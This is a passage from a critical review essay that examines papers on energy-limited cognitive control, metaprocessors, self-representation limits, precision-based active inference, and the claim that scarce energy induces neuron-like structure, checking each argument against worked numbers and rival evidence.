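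Neither paper simulates such a controller, but the 2024 paper shows how to begin simulating one. Standard simulations use a matrix to carry beliefs from one moment to the next. Fields and colleagues add one block to this matrix for energy and two that link energy to beliefs.

### Why a controller might evolve

A controller uses energy too, so it has to save more than it uses. Kuchling, Fields and Levin (2022), in *Metacognition as a Consequence of Competing Evolutionary Time Scales*, try to show when it does. They define a metaprocessor as a regulator with its own memory that controls a lower-level process. A thermostat is one if the thermostat and the furnace count as a single system. It needs little memory because room temperature changes slowly. In *E. coli*, a slow chemical modification adjusts the sensitivity of CheY, a protein that acts as a fast switch and helps steer the bacterium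 towards food.

Their proof considers a system that receives n₁ bits that change quickly, once every τ seconds, and n₂ bits that change more slowly, once every τ₂ seconds. Processing a bit takes m steps, each of which needs energy ε. Processing all the bits in every cycle takes (n₁ + n₂)mε. If the system processes the slow bits only when they change, the average falls to

(n₁ + (τ/τ₂)n₂)mε + Δ

where Δ is the energy needed to notice a change and redirect resources. Separate processing therefore saves energy if Δ is less than (1 − τ/τ₂)n₂mε.

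If a system has 20 fast bits and 80 slow bits, takes ten steps to process each bit, and its slow bits change one-tenth as often as its fast ones, processing everything takes 1,000ε per cycle. Processing the slow bits separately brings the total to 280ε plus Δ, which saves energy if Δ is below 720ε. Kuchling and colleagues do not estimate Δ, but the condition is easy to meet in this example because checking all 80 slow bits every cycle, at one step each, would take only 80ε. If processing a bit also took one step, however, the possible saving would be 72ε, less than the energy used for checking.

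The algebra is simple, and the result depends mostly on the assumptions. One is that the system can process the two sets of bits independently, which fails if the right response to a fast signal depends on the slow ones. The theorem shows that recomputing things that have not changed is wasteful, but avoiding that waste does not require an executive, because each capability could have a small switch of its own.

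Kuchling and colleagues conclude that organisms with metaprocessors will "generically dominate" those without them. This assumes that organisms turn saved energy into offspring and that all else is equal, including the cost of building the regulator. In the example above, the net saving of 640ε at Landauer's minimum is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules. At one cycle per second, that is about 0.01% of the 20 femtowatts that Fields and Levin assume for a bacterium. Natural selection can act on differences that small in very large populations, but other differences between organisms could easily outweigh them.

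The paper has no new simulations and uses other groups' models to illustrate its argument. In one predator–prey model, learning by the prey alone made the populations oscillate and put the predators at greater risk of extinction. When both species learned, there were more predators and their numbers were steadier than when only one species learned. In models where two populations evolve against each other, researchers kept the system stable either by giving the populations a memory of past fitness or by tying reproduction rates to performance. Another model treated camouflage as a contest between two neural networks, one to generate the prey's patterns and one to detect them. The contest ended in either a balance or an extinction. These models make it plausible that memory and different rates of change help competing populations adapt. As Kuchling and colleagues describe them, none includes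 a comparison of energy use with and without a metaprocessor, so they do not test the theorem.

### What a system can know about itself

An executive would be more effective if it fully understood the capabilities it controls, but Fields and colleagues argue in the self-representation paper that no amount of extra machinery can give it that understanding. A single frame can read only the bits in its own sector, and building the frame takes many more bits than that. By their formula, a 16-bit decision tree takes 1,024 bits. They conclude that the frame cannot count its own parts or work out its own complete input–output function. It cannot do this for another frame either, because it cannot access all of that frame's bits. If the other frame belongs to a different component, a boundary also separates the two.

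Adding a meta-level doesn't help, nor does adding more levels above it, because each new level is another component. It can observe the levels below only through its boundary, and it can't observe its own workings any more than they can observe theirs. Fields and colleagues derive two limits on control from this. A component cannot deliberately turn another component's capability into a specific different one, and it cannot determine which change of context made another component behave differently.

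The counting step is weak, because writing down the number 1,024 takes 11 bits, not 1,024, and a system with memory could combine many readings. Fields and colleagues also cite a theorem by the computer scientist Edward Moore, which is a better foundation. Moore showed that no finite series of tests can establish what a black box computes, because a different box could pass the same tests and behave differently on the next one. This limits what a system can learn about itself by observation. A system could still contain a full description of itself, as programs that print their own source code do, but it could not confirm by testing that the description was complete. Fields and colleagues accept that systems can have useful self-models, which they call heuristic.

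An executive can still control a great deal within these limits. It can supply or cut off energy without knowing how a capability works, just as someone can switch off a radio without understanding electronics. "Self-control" then means that one part of a system influences the others and learns roughly what to expect, but can't guarantee the result. Fields and colleagues apply this to the story people tell about themselves, which they regard as a summary made after the fact rather than the source of control. They cite the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who found that people explained their own behaviour using commonly held theories rather than its actual causes. Such findings are compatible with the theorem but cannot test it, because the theorem would still apply if people knew themselves much better.

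Fields and colleagues also apply the theorem to artificial neural networks, which they expect to make up explanations of their own behaviour, as people do. They claim that a network cannot represent whether it is being trained or used, even if it receives a signal from the switch between the two modes, because the signal is constant within each mode. This does not follow, because the network could distinguish the modes if the signal had one value in training and another in use.

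### What an action leaves unchanged

A controller must also account for the side effects of switching behaviour. In artificial intelligence, the frame problem is the difficulty of specifying efficiently what an action does not change. Painting a cup changes its colour but not its position, and a robot can't check every fact about the world after every action. Fields and Glazebrook (2023) pose a quantum version of this problem in *Separability, Contextuality, and the Quantum Frame Problem*, asking whether an action changes the entanglement between parts of the environment. If it does, a model in which causes act only locally will miss some of the action's side effects.

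They argue that an agent can never establish that all the effects of its action are confined to one part of its environment, because it would have to measure entanglement to do so. Measuring entanglement requires more than one frame, and frames that commute count as one. The agent therefore needs frames that do not commute, and these have to be in separate components. Each component then has only one frame, so none can make the measurement. Adding a component to collect the others' results does not help, since it too has only one frame and receives only their results.

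Physicists do measure entanglement by having two observers measure separated particles and compare their results. Fields and Glazebrook reply that the observers have to assume that they interpret each other's reports in the same way and that nothing else interferes. The result is a limit on what an agent can establish without such assumptions. Fields and Glazebrook call the problem "algorithmically undecidable", which is misleading. In computer science, a problem is undecidable if no single procedure answers every case correctly, even with all the relevant information, whereas here the agent lacks the information.

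Energy use adds to the uncertainty. The exchange of fuel and waste heat also changes the environment, but the components that measure the environment have no access to that exchange. A grazing animal, for instance, alters the pasture it then senses. An executive that moves energy from one capability to another faces similar uncertainty and has to assume that most things stay the same.

### Precision control as a rival account

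In *Active inference and cognitive control*, Proietti, Parr and colleagues (2025), again including Friston, explain control without an energy budget. In their theory, a single precision parameter sets the balance between deliberation and habit. They simulated a driver who runs into unexpected problems on a familiar route. A standard active inference model learned to drive by habit while conditions were stable, but generally failed to resume deliberating when conditions changed. Proietti and colleagues therefore added a meta-cognitive level that monitors how the lower level updates its beliefs and can suspend a habit by raising the precision of deliberation.

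Visalli's comment *A promising new foundation for conflict and control*, published online in November 2025, explains why the standard model gets stuck. The model adjusts its confidence in deliberation according to how well deliberation and habit perform together. When a habit fails, confidence in deliberation falls, even though the driver now needs to deliberate. The meta-cognitive level breaks this loop with an "optimistic simulation", which works out how much confidence deliberation would deserve if the driver relied on it. Visalli points out that the model needs this complicated remedy only because of its assumption about how confidence changes, and says experimenters should test that assumption.

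The model is difficult to test because it does not describe how a decision unfolds within a trial, and psychologists who study control rely heavily on reaction times. In the Stroop task, people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. In the flanker task, they respond to a symbol surrounded by distracting ones, and in the Simon task, to a stimulus whose position is irrelevant but misleading. Conflict delays slow responses more than fast ones in the Stroop and flanker tasks, but delays fast responses more in the Simon task. Visalli asks how a single process of adjusting precision could produce both patterns. Mišić and colleagues derive reaction times from a precision model, but for shifts of attention rather than conflicts between responses.

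Proietti's account is still closer to being tested than the energy account. It has a working simulation, and Visalli thinks the quantities it calculates, such as surprise and conflict, are good candidates for comparison with brain activity. The energy account implies that a hungry animal should attend more to finding food, but most theories of motivation predict the same. A more distinctive test would measure how much energy particular capabilities need and check whether those amounts predict which ones an organism shuts down first. The papers give efficiencies for some molecular switches but no measured f(n) for any capability of a real organism.

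Maramotti, Parr and colleagues tested a related model in *Understanding mechanisms of voluntary engagement of mental effort using active inference* (2026). Twenty healthy young adults did the Stroop task, once with maximum effort and once as relaxed as possible. The researchers fitted a model to each person's behaviour, with one main parameter for the habit of reading the word and another for the motivation to answer correctly. When participants tried hard, their preference for correct answers was stronger, but their reading habit showed no consistent change. This suggests that people exert control by caring more about the goal rather than by suppressing the habit directly. The researchers adapted their model from an earlier active inference model of the Stroop task, so the experiment did not test the vicious circle or the optimistic simulation.

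## Neuron-like structure as a result of limited energy

An organism short of energy can switch off capabilities over short periods and can also change its shape over longer ones. In their 2022 paper on neuromorphic development, Fields and colleagues claim that any system that obeys the free energy principle will develop a neuron-like structure if it can change its shape but has little energy available at each point of its boundary. In such a structure, many inputs converge on a few summaries, with each level coarse-graining the one below, and the outputs branch out again.

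"Neuromorphic" originally described electronic chips that imitate nerve tissue. Fields and colleagues apply it to anything whose shape does part of its computing. In a neuron, the length and width of a branch affect how long a signal takes to travel along it, and learning partly consists of growing or losing spines, the small outgrowths where many inputs arrive. Plants, fungi, amoeba-like cells and bacterial films also use their shapes this way, so they count as neuromorphic.

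The argument adds two assumptions to the free energy principle. One is that signals are uneven across the boundary, so some areas contain patterns worth finding. The other is that energy is scarce enough to allow only a "few" cycles of classical computing on each bit. With unlimited energy, a system could approach perfect prediction of its environment. In the quantum version of the theory, the system and its environment would then become entangled and no longer be separate systems.

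### What is worth recording

To make predictions, a system has to compare new readings with records of old ones. By Landauer's principle, recording always takes energy, whereas reversible processing need not. Fields and colleagues conclude that limited energy constrains recording more than anything else the system does. A system should therefore record only what helps it predict, and they expect it to concentrate on groups of bits with high mutual information.

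Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another:

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y))]

The sum covers all pairs of values, and the logarithm compares how often each pair occurs with how often it would occur if the variables were independent. For two sensors that are each on half the time, mutual information is 0 if they are independent, 1 bit if they always agree, and 0.53 bits if they agree 90 per cent of the time.

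Suppose a system has eight sensors in two groups of four, and the sensors in each group give nearly identical readings. At Landauer's minimum, recording all eight bits takes 2.4 × 10⁻²⁰ joules. Recording one summary bit per group takes 0.6 × 10⁻²⁰ joules and loses little information, but computing the summaries also takes energy. If the system erases the six surplus bits one by one, without exploiting their similarity, that takes another 1.8 × 10⁻²⁰ joules and cancels the saving. The argument therefore holds only if processing between the sensors and the record is nearly reversible. Fields and colleagues expect quantum coherence to make it nearly reversible in cells, but the evidence for that is thin.

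Real neurons do not fit the premise well either. Fields, Glazebrook and Levin (2022) calculate in *Neurons as hierarchies of quantum reference frames* that each of a neuron's 30,000 synapses, its connections with other neurons, could record at most 8.3 million bits per second if the cell devoted all its energy to its synapses. They reduce this to about 100,000 because neurons use most of their energy to generate and transmit electrical pulses, so sending signals takes more energy than recording them. Summaries might still save energy by reducing the number of signals, but that would be a different argument.

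Signals can also have high mutual information without being predictable over time. If eight lights flicker in unison but at random, you can tell the state of all eight by looking at one, but you can't predict what they will do next. Recording one light instead of eight compresses the data without improving the forecast. To reduce future surprise, a system needs to find signals that help predict later ones.

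### Combining partial views

Knowing what an object is usually reveals little about where it is, and the brain processes the two largely in separate pathways. With ten objects and ten places, a combined record needs entries for 100 pairs, while separate records need 20 entries in total. Fields and colleagues argue that separating signals like these simplifies a model and reduces the energy needed to update beliefs.

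When groups of signals carry information about each other, combining them at a higher level can reveal a larger pattern. For example, a rustle and a moving shadow may together indicate a predator. Combining signals loses detail, so it helps only if the higher level gains more predictive power than the lower level loses. Fields and colleagues say this happens whenever the groups have significant mutual information.

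Whether combining two groups of signals is useful also depends on how the system combines them. If the groups always agree, an operation that reports whether they differ always gives the same answer, so it is useless. But if two doors open and close independently, and an alarm sounds whenever exactly one is open, the doors have no mutual information, yet together they predict the alarm perfectly. A system that looked only for pairs of signals that predict each other would miss this pattern. Searching larger sets would find it, but the number of possible sets grows quickly, as would the energy needed to search them.

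Fields and colleagues compare the resulting hierarchy to tomography, the reconstruction of a whole from partial views. A PET scanner detects radiation along many lines through the head. One reading does not show where along its line the radiation came from, but a computer can combine the readings into a three-dimensional image. Similarly, each quantum reference frame measures one "slice" of the boundary, and higher levels combine the slices into an estimate of the boundary's overall state.

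Tomography requires many measurements, which is a difficulty for an argument about saving energy. For a quantum system with d dimensions, reconstructing a state takes about d² measurements, and reconstructing a process that changes states takes about d⁴. Fields and colleagues use this scaling in the neuron paper to explain why brains have so many connections. They set d at 100 for a 100-bit input, which gives 10⁸ measurements, and estimate that about 100,000 neurons could make them. But a 100-bit system normally has 2¹⁰⁰ dimensions, which makes d⁴ about 10¹²⁰. Fields and colleagues acknowledge that the brain must approximate and use attention to reduce its input, but with 2¹⁰⁰ dimensions those shortcuts would have to eliminate nearly all the measurements, and the formula would not explain the number of connections.

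In the final step, Fields and colleagues give the hierarchy a physical shape by assigning each bit on the boundary a location and using mutual information to define the distance between groups of bits. A system that can change shape could then gather related inputs on one branch and join related branches further up. However, the locations do not affect the total exchange of information with the environment, so the formalism describes a system that reorganises how it reads a fixed set of signals. Real dendrites, the branches through which a neuron receives signals, can also grow towards new signals.

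The paper does not simulate this development. Even if a branching hierarchy were the most efficient structure, a system might not reach it, because every small step towards it could temporarily reduce efficiency. Wright and Bourke (2023), in *The mesoanatomy of the cortex, minimization of free energy, and generative cognition*, accept that neuromorphic computation can be seen to emerge inevitably from the principle, but say that how actual cells realise it still needs to be explained. They offer their account of how the cortex develops in the embryo as part of that explanation.

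### Neurons as measuring devices

In the neuron paper, Fields and colleagues describe a neuron as a hierarchy of measuring devices. Synapses detect signals from other cells, dendritic branches combine them, and the cell body fires or not depending on the result. A branch may have about 1,000 spines. Some receive signals from the same neighbouring neuron, some from different neurons that are active together for a reason, and others receive signals that coincide only by chance. The branch can distinguish these cases more easily if correlated inputs are grouped together on it and random ones are far from the junctions.

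This account predicts that branches that send more informative signals should receive more "trophic reward", the supplies that keep them alive and growing. Fields and colleagues suggest testing this by measuring each branch's activity and the active transport of material along it. A correlation between the two would support their account of dendrites, but explaining it would not require the quantum formalism, since ordinary competition for supplies could also favour useful branches.

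Their biological examples suggest that control might be shallow in bacteria and deeper in complex cells. The bacterial switch CheY compares a single concentration with a threshold, while more complex cells have pathways that compare several quantities at once, each with its own standard. Scarcity of energy alone does not predict this difference, because a bacterium has much less energy than a complex cell. To explain it, we must also assume that the complex cell has more signals worth combining.

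The most detailed simulation cited in support of the neuromorphic argument comes from an older paper, Kiebel and Friston's *Free energy and dendritic self-organization* (2011). It modelled a dendrite with five segments and four synapses on each. Five groups of incoming fibres fired in sequence. The dendrite was set up to predict such a sequence along its length, but its 20 synapses began with random connections.

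The model adjusted the gain of each synapse (how strongly its input counted) according to how well the dendrite predicted that input. It kept synapses with high gain and reconnected the others at random. After about 30 rounds, all 20 synapses sampled the inputs in the expected order. The simulated dendrite then responded strongly to that sequence and weakly to scrambled ones, as real dendrites had in an experiment the year before. Its response also increased with the speed of the sequence up to a limit, as in the experiment. The model did not reproduce another experimental result, the increase in the relative response to sequences running in the opposite direction.

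Kiebel and Friston consider the search remarkable because there were 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, possible arrangements, but the model did not have to find the whole arrangement at once. If each synapse had a one-in-five chance of finding the right fibre on each try and then kept it, all 20 would be correct after about 17 tries on average. The harder problem is recognising a correct connection while the others are still wrong, and the simulation shows that reducing variational free energy can solve it.

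The simulation does not test whether limited energy produces a neuron-like shape. Kiebel and Friston specified the row of segments and the expected sequence in advance, and the model had no thermodynamic energy budget. Only the connections could change, so the dendrite could not grow a branch or add a level. *A Variational Synthesis of Evolutionary and Developmental Dynamics* (2023) reuses the simulation as an example of selection and stresses that a dendrite needs the right shape to predict its inputs.

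*Dendritic growth and synaptic organization from activity-independent cues and local activity-dependent plasticity* (2025) models the kind of growth mechanism that the neuromorphic argument leaves out. Chemical cues make dendrites lengthen and branch towards possible synapses. A local learning rule then keeps well-synchronised synapses and removes the others, and branches that lose many synapses tend to retract. The dendrites overshoot their final length, shrink back and stabilise, with lengths and synapse densities consistent with experiments. But the growth rule already includes branching, so the model does not show that a shortage of energy would produce branches.

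There is also laboratory evidence that neurons can learn as active inference predicts. In *Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks* (2023), researchers gave cultured neurons 32 signals generated by two hidden sources. The estimated connection strengths changed in the direction that reduces variational free energy, and the networks came to reflect which source contributed more to each signal. Drugs that altered the networks' activity made the match worse. The researchers inferred each network's generative model from its responses, so the experiment shows that active inference fits as a description of how the networks learned. It did not test how energy affects their shape.

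### Can the free energy principle induce anything?

The neuromorphic argument also depends on the free energy principle, and some of the principle's mathematics is in dispute. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, showed that different papers define a Markov blanket in different ways. One definition concerns which states directly influence which others, another concerns which states are statistically independent, and neither definition implies the other.

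Biehl and colleagues also constructed systems that satisfy both definitions but do not behave as the original derivation implies. In one example, the "belief" encoded by the internal states can be arbitrarily far from the correct posterior. A blanket alone therefore does not guarantee that a system appears to perform Bayesian inference. Later versions of the theory avoid these counterexamples by using the most likely internal state for each blanket state. But the blanket then fully determines the belief, so Biehl and colleagues ask why one should say that the internal states encode it. Their objections do not affect models that simply assume an agent minimises free energy, as the dendrite simulation does.

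Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, tested the free energy principle's assumptions on some of the simplest possible systems, with linear dynamics, random noise and weak interactions. The assumptions held only for a narrow range of parameters, and they required the system and its environment to influence each other symmetrically, which is unusual for living things.

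Their second objection is that the theory describes the average direction in which a system moves from a given blanket state, but an individual system's path also depends on its history. Aguilera and colleagues compare this to saying that a population maximises fitness on average, which is little help in predicting what one animal will do. In their weakly coupled models, the average matched the actual path only when there was no noise and the agent observed its environment without affecting it. This matters for development because an organism grows only once and cannot follow an average of many possible histories.

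*Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima* (Ramstead and Sakthivadivel, 2022) praised the rigour of this critique and discussed the ambiguity in how earlier papers described the movement of a system's most likely state. But it objected that Aguilera and colleagues had misinterpreted the relationship between surprise and variational free energy, including where each reaches its minimum. Correcting this would not by itself show that the required conditions are common in living things.

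These technical objections do not directly apply to the quantum version of the principle, which does not start from noisy classical dynamics. But the quantum version is even more general. A principle that describes everything that persists, including stones, cannot alone explain why some things become neuron-like. The explanation must come from the additional assumptions, together with some process that selects better structures.

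Fields and colleagues suggest that natural selection is such a process and can itself be described as minimising variational free energy. That description may be useful, but the conclusion follows just as well from saying that selection favours organisms that sense their surroundings accurately while using little energy. "Induces" is therefore too strong. The argument gives a reason to expect hierarchies where energy is scarce, signals have a layered structure, and selection or learning can find an efficient arrangement.

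Even this weaker claim is hard to test because "neuromorphic" is such a broad term. Fields and colleagues count as confirmation systems ranging from signalling pathways inside cells to the internet. But engineers designed much of the internet's structure, and branching has many causes. Snowflakes grow branches, which physicists also call dendrites, because of how water vapour reaches the crystal. These branches don't combine any measurements. A better test would vary the energy supply or the correlations between signals and check whether the depth of the hierarchy changed as predicted.

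### Artificial networks and physical weights

A node in ordinary neural network software takes in numbers and produces another number. Its position in a diagram of the network has no effect on the calculation. Fields and colleagues call such nodes "amorphic", and consider them not neuromorphic more because they have no shape than because they lack neuron-like pulses. A chip gives the network a physical layout and a need for energy.

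Fields and colleagues say that simulated changes of shape can be an important resource for neuromorphic computing. Kiebel and Friston's dendrite was simulated in software. A program that represents distances and delays and computes with them has the kind of shape that matters for the calculation, even without physical branches. The distinction between shaped and shapeless networks is therefore not the same as the one between software and hardware.

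Fields and colleagues make a more practical case for special hardware. Conventional computers usually store a network's connection weights in memory and retrieve them for each calculation. They say that moving the weights takes up most of the computing time and energy. If the physical connections themselves held the weights, the computer would not have to move them, which would be especially useful in devices with little power, such as drones. This would save energy whether or not the free energy principle is true. The hardware would not need a neuron-like shape either, since a flat, regular grid of electronic components can also hold weights.

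Fields and colleagues also support their view by pointing to a shift from backpropagation to methods in which each part of a network learns from local information. Backpropagation trains a network by sending error signals back through its layers. Local methods suit hardware in which communication takes a lot of energy. But backpropagation is still the standard way to train large networks, so the shift is weak evidence that limited energy pushes artificial systems towards neuron-like structure.
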